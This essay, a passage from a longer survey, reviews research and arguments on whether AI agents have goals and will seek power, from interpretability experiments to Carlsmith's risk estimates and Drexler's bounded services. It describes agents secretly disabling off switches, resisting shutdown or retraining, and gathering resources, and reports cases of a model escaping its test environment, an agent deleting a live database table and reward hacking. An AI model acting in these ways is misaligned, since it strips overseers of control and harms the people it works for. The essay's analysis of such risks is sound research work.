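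This kind of analysis can also reveal aims that the designers missed. An earlier paper judged a content recommender safe because its score came from the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the real user's clicks. But developers usually fit such a model to data about real users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The system may therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way by Kenton and colleagues' test.

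None of this requires examining the system's internals, and Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as an elaboration of the intentional stance. Under their definition, though, whether a system has goals is still a causal fact about it, and finding out requires an experiment.

### Six traits

By agency, Ngo means something more demanding than a mouse adapting to ice. He calls his six traits a starting point, not a complete account. He thinks a calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator is somewhat consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, and has slight traces of some other traits. A language-model agent of 2026 has the traits to a much greater degree, though some more than others.

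| Trait | Calculator | Route planner | Language-model agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None | Slight: tracks the car's position | Moderate: reasons about its own budget, tools and instructions |
| Planning: considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | None | Narrow: compares routes and nothing else | Substantial: makes open-ended plans with many steps |
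| Consequentialism: chooses by the value of outcomes | None | Limited: prefers early arrival | Partial: also acts on habits from training |
| Scale: takes account of distant and long-term effects | None | One journey | Up to a simulated year, with help from its record |
| Coherence: is unified behind the plan it judges best | None | Slight: has only one criterion to follow | Uneven: can lose track of its own plan |
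| Flexibility: adapts plans as circumstances change | None | Some: reroutes after a wrong turn | Uneven: gets around many obstacles but repeats some mistakes |

Scale and coherence are the traits in which these agents fall furthest short of the traditional picture of a single-minded AI. An agent can run a vending business for a simulated year, but Mona lost track of the café's orders, and Muse was idle for most of its three days in business. People are not perfectly coherent either, and Ngo notes that they often follow rules instead of weighing outcomes. The list usefully allows for partial cases, but it includes no procedure for measuring any of the six traits.

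### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl's thesis left the pursuit of goals undefined, but Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose an exact condition. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden.) They start from complete knowledge of a machine's internal workings and look for a consistent way to read its internal states as beliefs. Write m for the machine's state and ψ(m) for the belief that an interpreter assigns to it. When an input arrives and the state changes from m to m′, two things must hold:

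ψ(m′) = ψ(m) updated on the input by Bayes' rule

action in state m = the best action, for some goal, given the belief ψ(m)

In one example, the machine's state is a single number between 0 and 1. An interpreter can read this number as the probability that a hidden switch is in the first of two positions, and every input changes it exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The machine takes one action when the number is below about 0.119 and another when it is higher, which is the optimal policy for a particular set of rewards.

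The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. A machine with a badly wrong picture of its surroundings can still qualify if it reasons properly from that picture. We think about people in the same way, since we would say that someone who searches the wrong drawer for her keys still wants to find them.

Biehl and Virgo's condition requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes people and probably every language model. It is also too permissive, because the goal belongs to the interpretation and need not exist anywhere in the machine. An interpreter could choose a world with only one hidden state and the same reward for every action, and any machine would then count as acting optimally. As with utility functions, someone has to rule out trivial interpretations like this one.

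### Finding and editing a goal

Researchers have tried to find goals in trained networks, and their strongest method is to change something inside the network and see what happens. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a real version of the red-door problem. Their network had learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The choice wasn't random, since three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese across about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

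About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, the high values moved with the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

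They then edited a single number out of 32,768, and the network often went to the part of the maze that number represented instead of to the real cheese. This is the closest equivalent in a trained network to changing the exit's location in the planner. But the edit couldn't send the network everywhere in the maze, and moving the actual cheese steered it more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

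In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans instead. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner or model of the puzzle. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Probes that received only the picture of the board did far worse, so the network, rather than the probe, had done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

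Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network dropped an attractive route when it turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues changed the plans inside the network, it formed and carried out different ones. So training can produce a search that nobody programmed, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested. It is less clear that the network represents an objective, because Bush and colleagues mainly decoded future moves rather than a score for outcomes.

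### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a study of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, itself and the goal, and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from fully open to mazes. They ran the model 10 times on each of 10 grids for every combination of size and wall density.

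A standard search algorithm found the best moves for comparison. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The share was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

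Arghal and colleagues then put a locked door between the model and the goal, with a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short paths, the model took the path with a useless key on it 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always override this association.

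Next they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but they recovered little detail about the walls. After the model had reasoned, accuracy in reconstructing the grid fell from 75% to 60%. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, but the probe still got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to replace rough information about the grid and the long-range plan with clearer information about the next move.

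The decoded maps may also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of those matches must be chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded maps did, which is a problem for the view that the maps show what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe reducing an imprecise position to a single square, and allowing several candidate squares did improve the fit.

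Their editing was less successful than the editing on the maze network. They took activations from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different place and inserted them into the original run. None of 456 attempts at a single layer changed the model's move. Replacing every layer at once always changed it, but replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is almost the same as showing it another grid.

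Arghal and colleagues also tested models on grids with most of the squares hidden. GPT-OSS-20B did badly, and so did the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking, which newer models have since overtaken. Both backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends they had already seen. Behaviour like this counts against a high score for flexibility.

### What counts as a representation

Defining a goal as something represented inside a system assumes that we know what it means for a system to represent a goal. Ngo asks what, if anything, is explicitly represented in a human brain. People do have wishes, such as wanting to become a doctor, but nobody can point to the neurons that hold them. If we can't say what "represented" means for humans, the clearest example of a goal-directed system, then the term is a poor basis for a definition.

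Rajcic and Søgaard go further, arguing that two systems can pursue cheese by completely different internal means, so there may be no common pattern to look for. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. A mouse looking for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. They cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task rather than the goal itself. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned.

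The experiment shows that goals have no universal signature in a network's weights. This is weak evidence against finding goals in a particular system, because Mini and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues looked instead at one network's activations as it acted. The networks in the experiment were also simple classifiers, which sorted data points and had no outcomes to pursue.

A more basic limitation of probing is that a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the system uses it or that the information works as a goal. GPT-OSS-20B's instructions marked the goal square with a G. The probe found something like a belief about the square's location, but a probe for locations can't show whether the model was trying to get there, because a model told to avoid G would also need to know where it was.

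A better definition might be that an internal state represents a goal if changing it changes what the system works towards, in many situations, without making the system less skilful. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests for mechanisms that store and stabilise goal information, as opposed to the mere appearance of goals. By this standard, the maze planner has a goal, the lookup table doesn't, and the cheese network partly qualifies.

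A language-model agent's instructions are the easiest part of it to change. GPT-OSS-20B would presumably go to the key if told to, so much of the agent's goal is in text that anyone can read and edit. But its attraction to the useless key wasn't in its instructions and probably came from training. Goals like this are the ones developers would most need to find inside the network, and so far their tools work much better on small maze-solvers than on language models.

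## The case that capable agents will seek power

GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to go after useless keys added only a few moves. Some researchers expect far more capable agents to seek money, computing power and control without being told to, because these, unlike the keys, would help them reach their goals.

In an early version of the argument, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) predicted in *AGI-08 Talk* that a powerful chess-playing robot would try to stop people from turning it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. Omohundro (2016) explains in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off.

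Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives, meaning that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have them "unless explicitly counteracted". He expects such systems to improve themselves, because a better chess algorithm, for example, helps in every later game. He expects them to gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. He also expects them to protect the goals they have. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that the chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would end up playing less chess. There are exceptions, such as a system that has become very poor and might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

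Omohundro thinks these systems would also become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ever being better off. Competitors exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but an AI system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove every inconsistency it had the resources to fix. It would end up close to a maximizer of expected utility.

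Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which builds on Omohundro's drives, holds that some goals are useful for achieving many others. These include survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. The thesis doesn't cover every goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these goals are less helpful to an agent that aims to do nothing. Other researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis mathematically. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that the danger is as large as the thesis's proponents think.

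### An agent with a long project

Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Suppose a university gives such an agent a long list of conjectures and tells it only to settle them all, which will take about 200 days. The agent could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers, and more computing power would let it search through more possible proofs each day. If somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal on day 90, it won't settle the rest. The university didn't mention money, computers or survival, but an agent that looks for ways to finish the project has a reason to want all three.

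The strength of that reason depends partly on how likely the agent is to get caught. If there is a 20% chance that the university will switch the agent off before it finishes, and nothing else can go wrong, secretly disabling the switch could raise its chance of finishing from 80% to 100%. But if the university would catch it more than 20% of the time, and would then switch it off at once, the agent does better to leave the switch alone. So instrumental convergence can favour obedience when agents are weak or people watch them closely, and resistance when an agent is capable enough to avoid getting caught. The agent's exact goal also matters. An agent that only wants *somebody* to settle the conjectures has no reason to object if the university replaces it with a better one.

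### Three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith worries about agents that gain or keep power in ways their designers didn't intend. He contrasts these with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. The outage could do serious harm, but the system isn't hacking into other computers or resisting removal, so people can fix it. His argument concerns systems with three properties.

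A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. A system without this capability might seek power, but people could stop it fairly easily.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. If a system doesn't do this, the usefulness of power doesn't affect its behaviour. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it is using the plan to promote some objective. Carlsmith requires only that the system do something close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans, so it doesn't need to contain an explicit search or a utility function.

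A system is strategically aware if it models the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power over people would make possible. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner, but its model covers only the Go board, so it can't work out that a bigger computer would help it win. A strategically aware system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown about as accurately as a person could.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems with all three properties, mainly because they would be useful. Running a company, for example, involves choosing actions for their results while other people pursue their own plans. Splitting the job among several programs may not avoid the problem. One program could propose plans, another could predict their effect on earnings, and a third could check whether a panel of judges would find the plans legal. None of these programs would be trying to run the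 company, but together they would form a system that plans strategically.

One objection is that most people understand what power is good for but don't spend their lives pursuing it. Carlsmith replies that for most people, pursuing it isn't worth the trouble. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligent planners don't care about power. It also means the argument depends heavily on how easily AI systems could get power, and on whether they have anything like the ethical limits that restrain people.

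### Why the size of a goal matters

An agent whose goal ends this afternoon has little reason to gather resources. Suppose the theorem-proving agent would need ten days to get hold of enough extra computing power to double its speed. A project of T days would then take

10 + T/2 days

which is an improvement only if T is more than 20. The 200-day project would finish 90 days early, but a three-hour task would finish ten days late. The same goes for deception. An agent that behaves well for months in order to get more freedom later must care about what happens later.

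Short-term goals therefore seem safer, and Carlsmith thinks aiming for them might help. But a very capable system could do a lot of damage within hours. People also have long-term projects, such as running factories and winning elections, and will want to automate them. Even a developer who wants an agent with only short-term goals may not get one, because training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce longer-term goals.

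Training tasks are still much smaller than the world, but Richard Ngo argues that a system's goals may grow in scale when its concepts apply to new situations. Humans evolved in small groups, with no significant selection for caring about distant centuries, yet some people now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. Similarly, an agent that learned to amass resources in a simulation might keep doing so in the real world, which has far more of them. Agents trained by competing in a small arena might still try to outcompete each other on a much larger scale.

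This shows that goals can grow, but not that they usually do. Ngo notes that humanity's conquest of the planet didn't require anyone to plan over centuries, only many people who each invented a slightly better tool or explored a little further. He also thinks it is hard to tell how much people seek power because they have reasoned about its uses, and how much because evolution gave them a desire for it. An agent that learned to finish its assigned project might learn to care about projects in general, or it might stop when the project is done.

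### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith combines these ideas into an argument about what will happen by 2070. The table gives the probabilities he assigned in 2021, each conditional on all the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
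| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

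Carlsmith considers the two premises at 40% the most likely to fail. He gives two main reasons to think that safe systems may be much harder to build. First, developers often reward something that only roughly matches what they want. One system that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, even a good test can select for the wrong goal. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated creatures that could hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave. But he also thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that an agent would need a fairly specific set of incentives to fake good behaviour.

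He also gives a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to the disempowerment of humanity, because these are very different outcomes. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. After harm on that scale, governments might ban some systems and companies might recall others, although competition could tempt some of them to carry on.

Carlsmith cautions readers against relying heavily on these numbers. His result ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for the premises to about 40% with pessimistic ones. A long chain of premises can also lower an estimate, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. He therefore tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

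In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The figures in the table give about 10% if we treat it as certain that developers can build such systems and have strong incentives to, and keep the other four estimates unchanged. Treating those two premises as certain is a much smaller assumption now that companies build and sell agents than it was in 2021. Carlsmith published a shorter version of the argument in the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*. Bales and colleagues stress that AI systems could be dangerous just by being very good at tasks that help in gaining power, even if they weren't conscious and had no humanlike desires.

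### The argument in three steps

Katja Grace, the lead author of AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, reconstructs a shorter case that many people seem to have in mind. It assumes that people will build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and that nobody will make a special effort to reduce the danger. Then:

1. At least some of these systems will probably be goal-directed.
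2. The outcomes they prefer will probably be about as bad as human extinction.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually take control of its resources.

According to this argument, power-seeking makes even mundane goals dangerous. Grace's example is an AI system whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue. It might be very valuable to the company for a while, but it could also gather resources and power without regard for ethics, obeying only the laws that are still too expensive to break.

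Bostrom argues that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent system could still pursue a foolish goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon object that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

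Grace and Carlsmith both argue from the premises that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, that some of those goals will be bad for people, and that people will fail to stop the systems. But Grace leaves out any special effort to prevent the disaster, because her argument is meant to help people decide whether to make that effort. Carlsmith is trying to predict what will happen, so he has to account for regulation, early accidents and companies' fear of liability. Someone who expects people to respond well can therefore accept Grace's conclusion and still give Carlsmith's catastrophe a low probability. AI Impacts calls the three-step argument suggestive but not watertight, and Grace also has objections to it.

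### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One of the risks was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, and 125 of the experts claimed expertise in it.

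Experts in each risk estimated the probability that it would cause a catastrophe within five years. For AI pursuing its own goals, the average was 9% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. It was 8 percentage points higher, or about 17%, if they carry on as usual. Experts did not rate this risk among the five most severe overall. They did include false information in the five, although they thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

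These figures are higher than Carlsmith's and cover a much shorter period, but they measure something different. A catastrophe in the survey could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The category also includes systems that exploit flaws in their rewards, whether or not they seek power. Saeri and colleagues also warn that worried experts may be more likely to answer such surveys, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

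Some of the experts denied that AI has goals. One attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Another doubted that AI tools were yet advanced enough to create their own goals. A third replied by describing a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, presumably while working through a list of subtasks it had written for itself. This expert considered the subtask a goal of the AI's that conflicted with what people wanted, even if it arose quite differently from a human goal.

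That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI can't do harm without humanlike desires, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will seek power, since the agent gained nothing by deleting the table. Another expert expected the next five years to bring many narrow systems, each optimizing something like profit, user engagement or the running of a power grid. This expert thought these systems would cause many smaller harms rather than a single catastrophe.

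## The case that advanced AI need not pursue large goals

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, defends in detail the idea that AI will consist of many narrow systems. He argues that AI could come to do everything people do, and do it better, without any system that tries to reshape the world. He imagines a growing collection of services, some of which develop new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes a service as something that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

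### Broad ability from bounded tasks

An AI service can use broad knowledge to do a small task. Knowledge of law, psychology and organic chemistry would improve a translation program, but its task would still end with the last word of the text. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that even highly intelligent systems need not seek power. If any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, then a very high level can serve a very small goal. He argues that survival and extra resources are worth pursuing only for goals "of indefinite scope and duration". He also expects developers to train their systems for efficiency, which would remove any planning that doesn't help with the task.

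His test case is medical research. The AI researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system with the single task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler finds it hard to see why anyone would develop a system that treats all this research as one task. Suppose a foundation wants a drug for pancreatic cancer. With invented numbers, his division of labour might look like this:

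1. A search service reads the published research and lists 30 proteins that a drug could target. It has a week and a fixed computing budget.
2. The foundation's scientists pick a protein, and a design service proposes 1,000 molecules that might bind to it.
3. A service from a rival developer looks for reasons why each molecule would be toxic or useless.
4. A robotic laboratory tests the best 20 and reports the results.
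5. A planning service describes several possible clinical trials, with their costs, risks and benefits. The foundation's board, doctors and regulators choose one or reject them all.

Each service finishes its task in days or weeks. The foundation aims to get a drug to patients within ten years, but no single service needs that goal. The software could most easily acquire it at the fifth step. If the board told the planning service to run the whole programme and maximize the chance of approval, the service would have reasons to protect its funding for ten years and to win over regulators.

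Drexler doubts that boards will do this. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He expects AI to take direct control where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading. But strategy is usually slower. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike.

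Carlsmith replies that several programs with small tasks may together form a system that plans strategically. Drexler partly agrees. He points out that the world economy already acquires resources and improves its technology without any central plan, and compares this to a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light. But he sees no clear boundary between services and agents, and thinks that connected services might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. He also worries that people will deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs have since given AI agents that instruction, though only on a small scale.

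The technology has also developed differently than Drexler expected. He thought it implausible that training a single system to do everything would be the best way to get both skilful driving and witty conversation. Yet one general-purpose language model can now write software, haggle with wholesalers and manage staff. Such a model can still do one job and stop, so his point about bounded tasks still holds. The change is a bigger problem for his safety checks. He argues that collusion will be hard among many AI systems with different histories and conflicting aims. But if the same model both designs the molecules and looks for their faults, it may make the same mistake twice, or pursue the same hidden goal in both roles.

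### Tools that answer and don't act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose. On his account, a tool and an agent can both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as time saved. The tool then explains the result to the user, whereas the agent carries out the action.

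Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that agents will win because they are faster and learn better. The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and AI makes the rest of the job s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person's checks take up half the time, the job can never get more than twice as fast, however good the AI is. This would cripple a firm that trades in microseconds. The person's checks may also stop being much use. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

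How far this applies to other work depends on h. Suppose the cancer programme takes ten years and the board's decisions take one month in total. Even if AI made everything else ten times faster, the board would account for only about 8% of the shortened programme, so the foundation would gain little by removing the board. Grace (2022) similarly argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that someone who calculates quickly in her head may do better at buying groceries but has no real advantage in buying a house, because anyone would take the trouble to use a calculator for that. Agents should therefore have their biggest advantage in quick, frequent decisions, and a smaller one in the large decisions that matter most for control.

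Branwen argues that a system can learn from less data if it chooses the data itself. Suppose a drug is safe below some dose and toxic above it, and a laboratory wants to locate that dose to within a thousandth of the possible range. Choosing doses at random would take roughly 1,000 tests. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

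These are good reasons to let AI systems act while they learn, but they don't show that the systems need large goals. The dose-finder acts only on a range of doses, and AlphaGo acts only on a Go board. Some of Branwen's other examples are even smaller in scope, such as a network that chooses which part of an image to examine.

A tool can also recommend that it be given more control. According to *Tools want to become agents*, if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself. If a company's owner asks how to run the company, the tool might honestly answer that the owner should put it in charge. The owner can refuse, but that means giving up the plan the tool predicts would be best.

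### What buyers of agents want

By 2026, the leading AI companies were all selling agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents and that building them makes business sense. This is a setback for anyone who hoped that AI would only answer questions. But a customer who pays an agent to fix a program wants a working program, and would be annoyed if the agent then rented more computers in case of future bugs.

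Grace thinks buyers may prefer systems that pursue an outcome only up to a point. She calls these pseudo-agents, as opposed to utility maximizers. Strictly speaking, people are pseudo-agents too, since perfect maximization would take an impossible amount of computation. Her range of examples starts with a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees. A slightly more goal-directed system might also open and close the windows. A system close to a true maximizer might fund research, change the local culture and build a mining empire to maintain that temperature.

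Grace calls systems near the thermostat end of the range "weak pseudo-agents". Such a system might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move north". It could tidy very reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. A more sophisticated system might manage Walmart's strategy and forecast its markets without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains, because it didn't learn to behave that way.

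She gives an economic reason to expect such systems. If a maximizer with slightly wrong goals does great damage, then a system slightly closer to being a maximizer probably does slightly more damage, and customers will notice. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Suppose a delivery firm can use a conventional agent that earns $100 a day or a more inventive one that earns $120. Once every 50 days, the inventive agent does something that causes $2,000 of damage, an average of $40 a day. If the firm pays for all the damage, the inventive agent is worth only $80 a day, and the firm will choose the conventional one. If other people bear three quarters of the damage, the inventive agent is worth $110 a day to the firm, which will choose it instead. Grace accepts that this is a problem, and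 expects the market to produce more goal-directedness than would be best for society, though not necessarily a very high degree of it.

The sale of agents is therefore strong evidence that customers want systems that can complete tasks with many steps, and get around obstacles, without constant supervision. It is much weaker evidence that they want systems with goals that never end. Some customers do have such goals, because an investment fund can always make more money and an army can always get stronger relative to its rival. But most paid work has a point at which the customer wants the agent to stop.

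Even so, an agent can go too far in pursuit of a small task. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites a case where OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests. The model was still working on its assigned task. Customers pay for persistence, which can lead an agent to violate limits that nobody thought to mention.

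### Hard tasks and strange routes

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, doubt that weak pseudo-agents can stay weak. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whether or not it maximizes anything. They agree that an AI system could safely drive a car. But if the objective is something that all of humanity has failed to achieve, such as preventing every disease, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find a route that people haven't found. They think most such routes include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

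They expect people to ask for harder and harder things. Competition can make even an ordinary objective harder. For example, an election is harder for a party to win when its opponent has an excellent AI system for placing advertisements. Short time limits don't reassure them much either, because they think an AI system capable of taking over the world could do so in less than a year. Even a goal for the next few years might therefore give it a reason to take over.

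The first half of this argument is convincing. A system that can only repeat familiar methods won't solve a problem that those methods can't solve. The second half depends on where the system looks for new methods. AlphaGo tried tactics that never appeared in the human games it was trained on, but they all consisted of legal Go moves. A system that designs molecules could be just as inventive without considering how to deal with regulators. The worry is much stronger for an objective like ending disease, which involves hospitals, factories and governments.

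Jenner and Treutlein would count people and an AI working together as one goal-directed system, so dividing a very hard objective into small services isn't automatically safe. The division gives people a chance to reject dangerous steps if they can recognize them. But a plan may look good only because it includes tampering with the instruments that would have revealed the harm. Jenner and Treutlein believe that a safe way to achieve very hard objectives should exist, but that nobody yet knows how to build a system that will find it. They admit that their view of how hard an objective must be to become dangerous rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

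### Goals in ordinary words

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini accept that developers will build agents, but argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built on language models are safer than those that learn their goals from rewards. Unlike the boat-racing system that learned to drive in circles, a language agent can read the instruction "finish the race", and it has learned from human writing roughly what people mean by it. It also keeps its goals, plans and memories as text, which people can check.

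This is a good answer to one old worry, that a machine told to cure cancer would be too literal-minded to see that kidnapping patients is wrong. But an agent can understand an instruction without following it, and Jenner and Treutlein note that an AI system might know that people wouldn't want what it is doing. This knowledge would help only if developers could make the system act on it. Qwen 3.8 could presumably have explained why it is wrong to invoice strangers for work it hadn't done, but it still sent the invoices. An agent may also have goals beyond the instructions that people can read, as GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys suggests.

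Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a language model prompted to make only true statements may still make false ones. In human writing, people often promise to tell the truth and then lie or make mistakes, and a model that imitates human writing can imitate this too.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues would rather build a system that has no goals, which they call Scientist AI. In their view, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has almost no means to act. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could act only by stating probabilities, and its training would give it no preference about what happens in the world.

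It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and judges how likely each one is. An inference machine then uses the theories to work out the probability that an answer Y to a question X is correct:

P(Y | X) = sum over theories T of P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories of how a cancer drug works have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The drug has a 90% chance of shrinking a tumour if the first is right, and a 20% chance if the second is. Its overall chance of shrinking the tumour is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Since only one answer is correct, the system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects on the reader. In practice a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring it closer to the right answer.

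The system would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true. This is meant to stop the system from repeating human lies and errors.

Even a system that only predicts can influence events. If a forecast can sway an election, several forecasts might each come true once voters see them, and a system that chose between them would be choosing the winner. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. They would also have it start afresh with every question, so that it couldn't carry a plan from one answer to the next.

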